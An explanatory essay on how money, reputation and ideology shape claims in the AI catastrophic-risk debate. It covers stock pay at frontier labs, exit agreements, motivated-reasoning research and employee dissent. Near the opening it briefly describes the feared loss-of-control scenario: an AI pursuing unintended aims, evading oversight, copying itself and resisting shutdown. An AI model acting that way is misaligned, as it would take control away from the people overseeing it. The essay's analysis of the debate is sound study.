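# Financial, reputational and ideological stakes in the AI risk debate

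## The four camps and what each has at stake

The AI risk debate is about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and what companies and governments should do about it. Many people in the debate stand to gain or lose from its outcome. For example, an engineer who warns that AI could kill everyone may own shares in the company that builds it, and an investor who dismisses the warning may own shares in that company's competitors.

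Experts mostly fear two routes to catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People might use a very capable system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid. Or people might lose control of the system, which could pursue aims its makers never wanted, evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. Loss of control worries people most when they imagine AI systems building their own successors faster than humans can follow. The feared result is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at nearly every mental task.

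The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (2026) divides the case for doom into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper lists four ways that could happen. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful. Governments might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

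Insiders summarize all this as p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that experts rely on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field who has given an estimate himself, told CNN that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling".

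The guesses also concern different events. *AI Survival Stories* counts only the destruction of humanity. Other people count the collapse of civilisation, or a loss of control that leaves everyone alive. Two people can therefore agree about what is likely to happen and still give very different numbers, so it is worth checking whether they mean the same event before looking at their financial interests.

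### Who is in each camp

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their best-known voices are Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. The camp also includes employees such as Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people want. People in this camp typically say that AI is both dangerous and enormously useful, and that careful builders working under government rules can make the danger small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for laws that would slow the most advanced work, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

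The safety nonprofit camp consists of charities and advocacy groups that work to reduce catastrophic risk, and their donors. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, one of the most visible of these groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, argued in *Time* in 2023 for shutting down advanced AI development altogether. Jaan Tallinn, a donor, helped found several research centres in the field. People in this camp typically claim that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than people, and that the labs should not build one until somebody does.

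AI ethics critics are scholars and advocates who study present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, and who doubt or oppose the focus on extinction. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until she and the company parted in a dispute over her work on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave the camp's usual message to a Seattle television station on the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026: "we need our regulators paying attention to the real harms". KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) lists these as harms to the environment, workers, schools and healthcare.

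Accelerationists hold that AI should advance faster and with few restrictions. The accelerationists who matter most in this debate are investors. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which buys stakes in young technology companies. David Sacks, another venture investor, was the White House's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. They typically say that AI will do immense good and that regulation is the bigger threat. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), published by a16z, summarizes Andreessen's view that open markets should shape the technology's future and that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

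The four survival stories fit the four camps fairly well. Ethics critics tend to doubt that current methods will lead to extremely powerful AI. Many safety campaigners want the ban. Lab staff are trying to give their systems acceptable goals and to catch the ones that go wrong. Accelerationists expect powerful AI to be benign without much help from the state.

Other writers divide the debate into fewer camps. A 2023 essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, described "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", who discuss AI in terms of national security and competition with China. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna recognise only "boosters" and "doomers" among their opponents, according to the broadcaster KQED. Both schemes largely group lab staff with safety charities because they voice similar fears. That grouping is too broad for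 a study of interests, because only the labs sell AI.

### Financial, reputational and ideological stakes

A stake is something a person stands to gain or lose depending on which view of AI risk prevails.

An engineer with shares in a lab has a financial stake in the debate, and loses money if legislators decide that the lab's best model is too dangerous to sell.

A reputational stake is the standing a person could gain or lose among colleagues or with the public. A professor who has taught for years that chatbots are unreliable text predictors would look foolish if a chatbot seized control of a power grid. A researcher who has predicted disaster loses credibility with each year that passes without one.

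Someone has an ideological stake in the debate if its outcome could help or hurt a cause they support. For example, if a person opposes state control of business in general, that cause is set back when the public concludes that AI needs a licensing agency, even if the person owns no shares.

Most of the ideological stakes come from three sets of ideas. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and is a large source of money for AI safety work. If catastrophic risk from AI turned out to be negligible, the movement would have misspent a good deal of that money by its own standard.

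Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future should weigh very heavily, and in its strong form should outweigh everything else. The argument for the strong form multiplies probabilities by numbers of lives. If the future could hold a trillion lives, an act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, more than almost any present-day project can. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from a European advocacy group, objects that these probabilities are personal judgements rather than observed frequencies, and that human rights cannot be multiplied. The group accepts the modest version, that future people matter.

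The best-known statement of accelerationism is Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". AlgorithmWatch treats accelerationism as a relative of longtermism, equally focused on the far future but more optimistic about it. Safety campaigners and accelerationists would both dislike the comparison, but it explains why each camp thinks the other is endangering a vast future.

### Divisions inside the camps

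People within each camp disagree. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who stayed, publicly backed him and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Amodei maintains that safe development is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already want to stop training new models.

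Worried employees don't necessarily work for complacent bosses. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote in a post quoted by the writer Cal Newport that concern generally rises with seniority.

Companies differ too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a July 2026 letter in which lab employees asked the US government to help prepare a way to slow AI down. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. According to Semafor, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the Meta employees who had signed and said he was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom".

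Among the nonprofits, donors and recipients have different financial stakes. A donor may own shares in AI companies even if the charity it supports owns none, while the charity has to worry about its next grant.

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes how the pro-AI side has begun to split over whether national security justifies restricting access to the most advanced American models. Sacks opposes such restrictions. The critics also differ among themselves. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to letting them crowd out everything else, whereas Gebru considers claims of existential risk overblown.

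Some people belong to two camps at once. Paul Christiano ran alignment work at OpenAI, left to found a safety nonprofit, and in September 2026 joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. That same week he wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, "most people could die". Because he has a stake in both camps, predicting his views from his interests requires deciding which interests to count.

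### What the camps say about one another

Each camp accuses the others of self-interest. In October 2025 Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. A year later Gebru, who is at the opposite end of politics, said of the labs' talk of existential risk that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture" (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026).

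Sacks and Gebru use the same phrase for nearly opposite schemes. Sacks thinks big labs want heavy rules because they can absorb fixed costs that a startup couldn't. Gebru thinks they want light rules, and that they advertise their products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves to escape liability under existing law. Both could be right if labs want heavy rules on some matters and light rules on others, but they are unlikely to both be right about the same bill.

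Safety campaigners criticize the labs' competitive motives. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 said the companies were locked in an "out-of-control race". Lab executives often say something similar about the rest of their industry. Amodei, for example, writes that commercial competition driving "a race to the bottom" is "very real".

### Explaining a view and refuting it

The accusations above tend to conflate which way a stake pushes a person's stated view with whether that view is true.

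Suppose a man who sells fire alarms tells a landlord that her building's wiring is dangerous. His trade may well explain why he raised the subject, but it is not evidence of the wiring's condition. An electrician could check the wiring without knowing what the man does for a living.

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Green, 2026) examines the effects of industry hype, chiefly how it concentrates power and resources in AI companies. It deliberately sets aside whether the hyped claims are scientifically valid, so its analysis could be correct in every detail without giving any reason to revise p(doom).

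The socialist magazine *Jacobin* published both sides of the issue on consecutive days in September 2026. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising their own work as supremely important and asking for investment to match. Leigh Phillips in effect replied with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), whose title summarizes the argument. Phillips's logic is stronger, because Seymour also calls extinction a fantasy, and that claim needs evidence about AI, not just about insiders' sales motives.

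In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing from the sceptical side, rejected Coxon's forecast but defended Coxon against attacks on his character. Marcus also usefully distinguished between what Coxon could testify to, which was how people inside two labs think, and what lay outside his expertise.

It can be hard to tell whether a warning helps or hurts a company financially. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's warning as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. The first reading assumes the warning would lose the company money, while the second assumes it would bring money in.

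Stakes still matter because nobody can yet inspect a superintelligence, and with so little direct evidence the public relies heavily on what insiders say. It is reasonable to give less weight to people who profit from being believed, but doing so only returns listeners to whatever they had reason to think before. Discounting a warning from someone who profits from alarm does not show that AI is safe. The same discount applies to an investor who says there is nothing to fear and whose holdings would suffer if lawmakers disagreed.

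## How a stake can change what people say and believe

Suppose an engineer who owns shares in a frontier lab tells a reporter that the lab's next model is safe to release. She may think it is dangerous but say otherwise to protect her shares. This is strategic speech, which means saying what serves one's interest whether or not one believes it. She may instead have come to sincerely believe the model is safe because that belief suits her, which is motivated reasoning. Or she may have thought since university that AI was fairly safe, and taken the job partly for that reason. This is selection, in which people choose jobs where their beliefs are common, or employers choose people who hold those beliefs.

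The newspaper quotation would be the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, someone would need to know what she says in private or what she thought before she had the shares.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic speech | A stake, and a belief that the speaker keeps | A public statement that differs from the private belief | Private messages, anonymous answers or share trades that contradict the public statement |
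| Motivated reasoning | A stake, and evidence open to more than one reading | A sincere belief that leans towards the stake | A belief that moves after the stake arrives, and that the person holds even in private and when accuracy pays |
| Selection | People who already disagree, and jobs that attract one side | A workforce that mostly agrees, although nobody has changed their mind | Beliefs that are older than the job and stay the same when the person leaves it |

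All three effects can occur in the same person. A graduate worried about AI risk might join a safety charity, become more worried because she mostly reads what her colleagues write, and then leave her remaining doubts out of a grant application.

Most of the good evidence on how a stake can change what people say and believe comes from fields outside AI in which researchers can assign stakes at random or collect many answers to the same question.

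### Strategic speech

Strategic speech is hard to detect because outsiders rarely learn what a speaker privately believes. The problem is smaller in reports of drug trials, which contain both the measured results and the authors' conclusions, so a reader can compare the two.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from an organisation that reviews medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared studies paid for by the makers of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also only 0.83 times as likely to agree with their results. This is the closest of the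 three findings to evidence of strategic speech, but it comes from six papers, and an author can sincerely read a weak result too generously.

Sloppy technique does not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. A company could still bias the evidence by choosing which comparisons to run. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by using psychiatric trials that compared exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. It found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial.

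Oostrom found that publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay unpublished, was an important part of the explanation. The published record could then mislead even if every published trial were honest. Pre-registration, in which researchers announce a trial before they know its result, may help. Labs and charities in the AI debate also decide which of their findings to publish, and an outsider who checks only the published ones for errors will miss this kind of bias.

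However, sponsors do not always gain from flattering numbers. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, and found the reverse of the usual pattern, as its title states. The written conclusions still leaned the usual way, favouring the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry money and 21 of 28 without, though chance could just about explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know if its drug works, and also wants other people to think that it does.

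### Motivated reasoning

If a researcher assigns people a side at random, their earlier beliefs cannot explain why the two sides differ. If she then asks for their private opinion and pays them to be right, they have little reason to lie. Any remaining difference is good evidence of motivated reasoning.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff ran an experiment in which 98 business students paired off as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had half an hour to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, the defendant paid the plaintiff what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward if the guess was close.

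The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, more than two-thirds of the award, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Other students had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. Their average gap was $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle.

Telling people about the bias did not reduce it. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, students who had heard about it expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. Similarly, an AI commentator who can explain how money has distorted other people's judgement may still miss the same bias in their own.

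The bias seems to arise while people read. An earlier experiment by the same group varied whether students learned their side before or after studying the file, and those who knew beforehand settled less often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that people evaluate information selectively, so someone who already knows she is the plaintiff gives more weight to the plaintiff's witnesses. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated this experiment and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. The effect was so small that one statistical test favoured a model with no effect, though the paper still counts the replication as a success. The original figures are probably best read as an upper estimate.

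Students in an invented lawsuit have no experience and little to lose, so practised arguers might do better. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assign sides by lot, and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, each debater estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, with a cash prize for accuracy. In a debate on free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement concerned the share of British respondents who saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

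At the start of the tournament, the two sides held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that helped it. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap was about 5 points, and most of that remained the next day. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Experienced debaters showed about half the effect on factual questions, but were as overconfident as novices about the strength of whichever side they had drawn. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side also scored higher, which suggests that people might be prone to this because it is easier to persuade others of something one believes.

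People who assess risk professionally show the same tendency. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law article on settlement decisions, reports that psychological experts given the same facts about a criminal defendant gave higher risk scores when they believed the prosecution had hired them than when they believed the defence had.

It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. Seven points is a modest shift, about 30% of the average effect in comparable laboratory studies, and far too small to turn a p(doom) of 1% into one of 50%. But the effect could be larger for a lab employee, who may hold her position for five years with most of her savings at stake, than for debaters who had held theirs for fifteen minutes with a trophy at stake. Nobody can run an experiment with stakes like hers. The evidence on AI is also much more ambiguous than a 27-page file, which leaves more room to read it selectively.

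### Selection

Selection can produce a lopsided group even when nobody is dishonest, deceives themselves or changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 graduates worry about catastrophic risk from AI and 1,000 do not. If 10% of the worried graduates and 1% of the others join safety nonprofits, the nonprofits gain 100 worried employees and 10 unworried ones, so about 91% of the new staff are worried.

The worried pool is probably smaller than the unworried one. If only one graduate in ten is worried, then out of 10,000 graduates the nonprofits hire 100 of the 1,000 who are worried and 90 of the 9,000 who are not, so 53% of the staff are worried. In both cases, worried people are ten times as likely to join, so the odds that a staff member is worried are ten times the odds that a graduate is.

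A poll of the staff would therefore mostly measure who applied. A finding that 91% of them are worried would be very little evidence about AI, just as near-unanimous belief among priests is little evidence about God. It wouldn't be evidence that the staff are wrong, either. Most vaccine researchers presumably thought well of vaccines before they trained, and they were right.

Who joins and who stays also affects the mix of views at frontier labs, but the direction of the effect is harder to tell there. People who think the work is indefensible mostly stay away, while others join because they are worried and hope to make it safer. The mix depends on how many of each kind apply and how long they stay.

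### All three routes at once: central banks and quantitative easing

In real institutions, the ways a stake can change what people say and believe are difficult to separate, as a dispute among economists over quantitative easing (QE) shows. Under QE, a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. Central banks employ many of the researchers who study whether QE works, so in effect they evaluate their own policy.

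*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) covers 54 studies of the effects of quantitative easing on output or prices. Every study with a central-bank author found a statistically significant effect on output, while only half of the purely academic ones did. The estimated peak gain in output averaged 1.57%, and estimates were about 0.7 percentage points higher when all of a study's authors were central bankers than when none were. Central bankers also used more favourable adjectives in their summaries.

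Central-bank researchers seem to have an incentive to report larger effects on output. Those who did went on to better careers, and an estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with about half a step of promotion. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said management always reviews papers before release, and another 21% said it often does.

Researchers at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders disliked QE, found smaller effects on output than academics did. This would fit with economists leaning towards their employer's view, though the statistical evidence for it is weak. Selection could also explain it, since economists who distrust intervention may prefer to work at the Bundesbank. Fabo and colleagues acknowledge that believers in policy may choose central banks while sceptics end up in universities, and that they have no direct evidence either way. Academics aren't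 neutral either, because journals prefer positive findings, which gives them a reason to report that QE had an effect.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that a few extreme estimates drive the gap in estimated effects. When they gave outliers less weight, the gap was no longer statistically significant in most versions of the analysis, but the findings on tone and careers held up. Fabo and colleagues answered in *Fifty shades of QE: Robust evidence* (2023) that the extreme estimates come from respectable and influential papers, so there is no reason to shrink them. They found a positive gap across the whole range of estimates, but admit that it was mostly not significant.

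The evidence linking employer to tone is therefore fairly solid, and the evidence linking employer to the numbers is suggestive. To find out how these links arise, someone would have to follow the same economists as they changed jobs. A few prominent people in the AI debate have made similar moves, and surveys have also compared AI experts by employer.

### How much a warning should count

A listener who cannot tell which route produced a warning can still ask how likely the speaker was to give it anyway.

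Suppose a campaigner whose funding depends on public alarm would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.9 if the danger were high and 0.6 if it were low. The likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, measures how strongly the warning supports the claim that the danger is high. For someone without that incentive, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2, which gives a ratio of 4.5.

The listener multiplies her prior odds by the ratio. If she initially thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was high, her odds were 1 to 9. The campaigner's warning makes them 1.5 to 9, or about 14%, while the other speaker's makes them 4.5 to 9, or 33%.

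So a self-interested warning is still evidence, though weak. Ignoring it means setting the likelihood ratio at 1, which is correct only if the campaigner would warn equally often whatever the danger. Her silence would be stronger evidence than her warning. She stays silent with probability 0.1 if the danger is high and 0.4 if it is low, so silence divides the odds of high danger by four.

The calculation also explains why statements against interest, meaning claims that would harm the speaker if people believed them, are stronger evidence. An employee whose shares would fall if the public became alarmed has reason to keep quiet. She might warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were high and only 0.03 if it were low. Such warnings would be rare, but the ratio would be 10. A mild example comes from the QE dispute, where three of the four economists who defended the finding about central-bank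 research in 2023 held central-bank posts themselves.

To learn from a speaker's sacrifice, a listener must judge it correctly. What an AI company gives up by making a statement is often unclear, as the conflicting reactions to Evan Hubinger's warning before Anthropic's share sale showed. A person who gives up money may also gain fame. And a sacrifice is evidence that the speaker believes the statement, which is useful only if the speaker is in a position to know whether it is true. Someone who cannot tell high danger from low would warn equally often in both cases, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 however much she sacrificed.

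The combined strength of several warnings depends on how independent they are. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by about 58. If the ten come from colleagues who have all read the same internal memo, they may be little stronger as evidence than one warning.

### Why disclosing a stake can fail

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on such conflicts involve disclosure. The idea is that listeners who know about an adviser's stake will discount the advice by the right amount.

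*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants used an adviser's estimate to guess the value of a jar of coins, and earned more the more accurate they were. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the participant guessed high. When the experimenters disclosed this conflict, participants guessed higher and earned less than when they didn't know about it.

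After the conflict of interest was disclosed, listeners discounted the advice less than they should have, and advisers exaggerated more. To use invented figures, an adviser who would have said $24 for a $20 jar might say $30 after disclosure. The listener might subtract $4, think that is sceptical enough, and guess $26.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Some advisers feel that disclosing their conflict of interest entitles them to push harder, an effect called moral licensing. Others expect people to discount their advice, so they raise their figures to compensate. Concern for reputation does not necessarily prevent biased advice, which matters because the AI risk debate is largely among public figures. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports experiments in which advisers with reputations to protect gave little biased advice until disclosure was introduced.

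Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. If so, disclosure works best against strategic speech that listeners can easily recognise, and helps much less against motivated reasoning, where the adviser seems honest because she believes what she says.

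Listeners most need to know how likely a speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false, and disclosure doesn't give them that number. They may learn that an executive owns a billion dollars of stock in an AI company, but not whether he would be 20% or 60% likely to offer a false reassurance. Declaring his shares also doesn't require him to write down the weaknesses of his own case, which is what helped the business students.

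## Lab employees: shares, contracts and the price of speaking

Employees of frontier labs receive much of their pay in shares. OpenAI awarded its roughly 4,000 employees an average of about $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The nearest precedent among large technology startups is Google, which awarded about $250,000 per employee, adjusted for inflation, before it went public in the early 2000s. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the awards at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue. The average for 18 technology companies in the year before they went public was about 6%.

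A few very large awards can raise an average substantially, so the typical OpenAI employee probably receives less than the $1.5 million average. That employee still has a lot of money that depends on one company.

### How shares turn into cash

A new employee's shares vest, or become hers, in instalments, usually over about four years, and if she leaves early she forfeits the rest. Even vested shares are hard to sell while the company is private, and staff mostly have to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they can turn shares into cash. If the company floats on the stock market, a lock-up usually stops staff from selling for the first few months. An outside investor who becomes worried about a public company can sell the same day, but a worried lab employee may have to keep most of her savings in the company for years.

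OpenAI's tender offers have grown quickly. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $157 billion. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that only about 400 people qualified, because sellers had to have received their stock more than two years earlier, and that each could sell at most $10 million. In October 2025 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk's SpaceX*, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion more from them at a valuation of $852 billion (Calcalist, *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*). The valuation rose more than fivefold in 20 months. Stock worth $1 million at the first sale would have been worth somewhat less than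 $5.4 million at the last, because OpenAI issued new shares in between.

Many employees chose not to sell. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but Newsio (2025) reports that only about two-thirds of that was sold, which people inside the company took as a sign of confidence. Anthropic's staff sale in early 2026 also fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly offered. Citing The Information, the Chinese financial site 金融界 suggests in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026) that some staff preferred to wait for the IPO.

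An employee who keeps her shares presumably expects the price to rise, and it would probably rise if AI became much more powerful. People who fear powerful AI also expect AI to become much more powerful, so keeping shares doesn't show that these employees privately think AI is safe.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the sale made thousands of employees extremely rich, at least on paper. The shares closed at around $97 on the first day and fell to $85 the next afternoon, as technology stocks dropped generally. An employee with $5 million of stock at the first day's close had lost about $620,000 by then. The general drop could explain that loss without anything Anthropic's staff had said about safety.

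Stakes at the other labs are harder to compare. According to The Decoder, Mark Zuckerberg has offered top recruits to Meta packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people away from OpenAI. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, pays staff partly in its own shares. A ban on one model would hurt those shares less because Alphabet also earns money from search advertising. Alphabet owns a large stake in Anthropic too, so a DeepMind engineer gains a little when Anthropic does well.

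Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026. When SpaceX went public later that year, thousands of current and former employees became millionaires, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). But they included welders as well as programmers, and many of them have nothing to do with AI.

### What a pause would cost an employee

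An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $2.5 million if a government-ordered pause in training new models halved their price. The pause might also save her life, so she needs to put a price on that chance to compare the two.

US government agencies value a life at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists derive such figures from how people treat small risks. If workers want an extra $1,300 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they implicitly value a life at $1,300 × 10,000, or $13 million.

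On that valuation, she gains from the pause only if it lowers her chance of death by more than 2.5 / 13, or about 19 percentage points. If her p(doom) is 10%, she would lose from the pause even if it made AI perfectly safe, because it could lower her risk by at most 10 points. The threshold rises with wealth, from about 6 points for someone with $1.5 million in shares to about 77 points for someone with $20 million.

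The calculation leaves out a good deal, and most of the omissions make a pause look worse than it should:

- The $13 million figure comes from ordinary people facing tiny risks. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for $13 million, and rich people generally pay more for safety than poor ones. If she values her life at $50 million, the threshold falls to 5 points.
- She may have a family. If she values the lives of a partner and two children as highly as her own, the total is $52 million and the threshold is again about 5 points.
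- She may care about strangers. If she counts each of the world's 8 billion people as worth a single dollar to her, extinction costs her another $8 billion, and a pause is worth having if it lowers the risk by 0.03 points.
- She may already have sold some shares. If she cashed out $3 million in a tender offer and has $2 million left, the pause costs her only $1 million, and the threshold is just under 8 points.

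A little altruism therefore outweighs a lot of stock, at least on paper.

More importantly, the comparison omits the fact that one engineer does not decide whether there is a pause. If speaking out has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing one about, her expected loss on the shares is $250. The expected gain in safety shrinks by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change, but both the loss and the gain are now trivial compared with an angry manager or a missed promotion.

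An employee has little reason to lie to protect the share price, because her lie would barely affect it. She also has little reason to be careful about what she believes. If she wrongly decides that her work is safe, her mistake barely changes what happens to the world, and she enjoys her job more. So shares probably affect what employees say mainly through motivated reasoning and through who applies for the job, rather than through calculated dishonesty. A contract that fines an employee personally for speaking, however, gives her a direct financial reason to stay quiet.

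### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. This penalty affected only the person who spoke, even if nobody listened, whereas a fall in the share price would affect all shareholders.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that departing staff had to accept or risk losing their vested equity. He expected to forfeit about $1.7 million, which by his account was around 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox revealed the terms the following month, Sam Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and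 that he had not known about the provision but should have. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said. But the agreements probably did more damage through the people who signed them. Signers could praise OpenAI but not criticise it, so the public heard a more reassuring mix of opinions than former staff held. Because signers could not mention the agreement, listeners did not know to correct for this.

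OpenAI also had a less visible hold over former staff, because vested shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't sell them. Goldman reports that OpenAI's earlier tender offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors. In June 2024 the company told staff that current and former employees could participate equally. That December, however, it still gave current staff priority if too many people wanted to sell. Current employees could each sell the full $10 million in shares, while former employees could count on selling only $2 million.

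In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and most of what worried them was legal. Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns.

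California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has filled part of the gap since it took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers from punishing or silencing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These laws mainly protect employees who report concerns to managers and regulators. They give much less protection to an employee who posts her fears on social media, and most of the AI risk debate happens in public.

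### Was the dissent of 2026 costly?

In 2026, many lab employees spoke about the dangers of AI, which suggests that money was not their only motive. How strong this evidence is depends on what they risked by speaking.

The largest public statement was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter on preparing for an international slowdown. A copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Based on Fore's staff numbers, roughly 8% of OpenAI's employees and about a fifth of Anthropic's had signed by then.

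Signing cannot have taken much courage for most of these people. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories want the option of a pause, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The slowdown they asked for would bind every lab together, so no signatory was proposing that her own employer fall behind.

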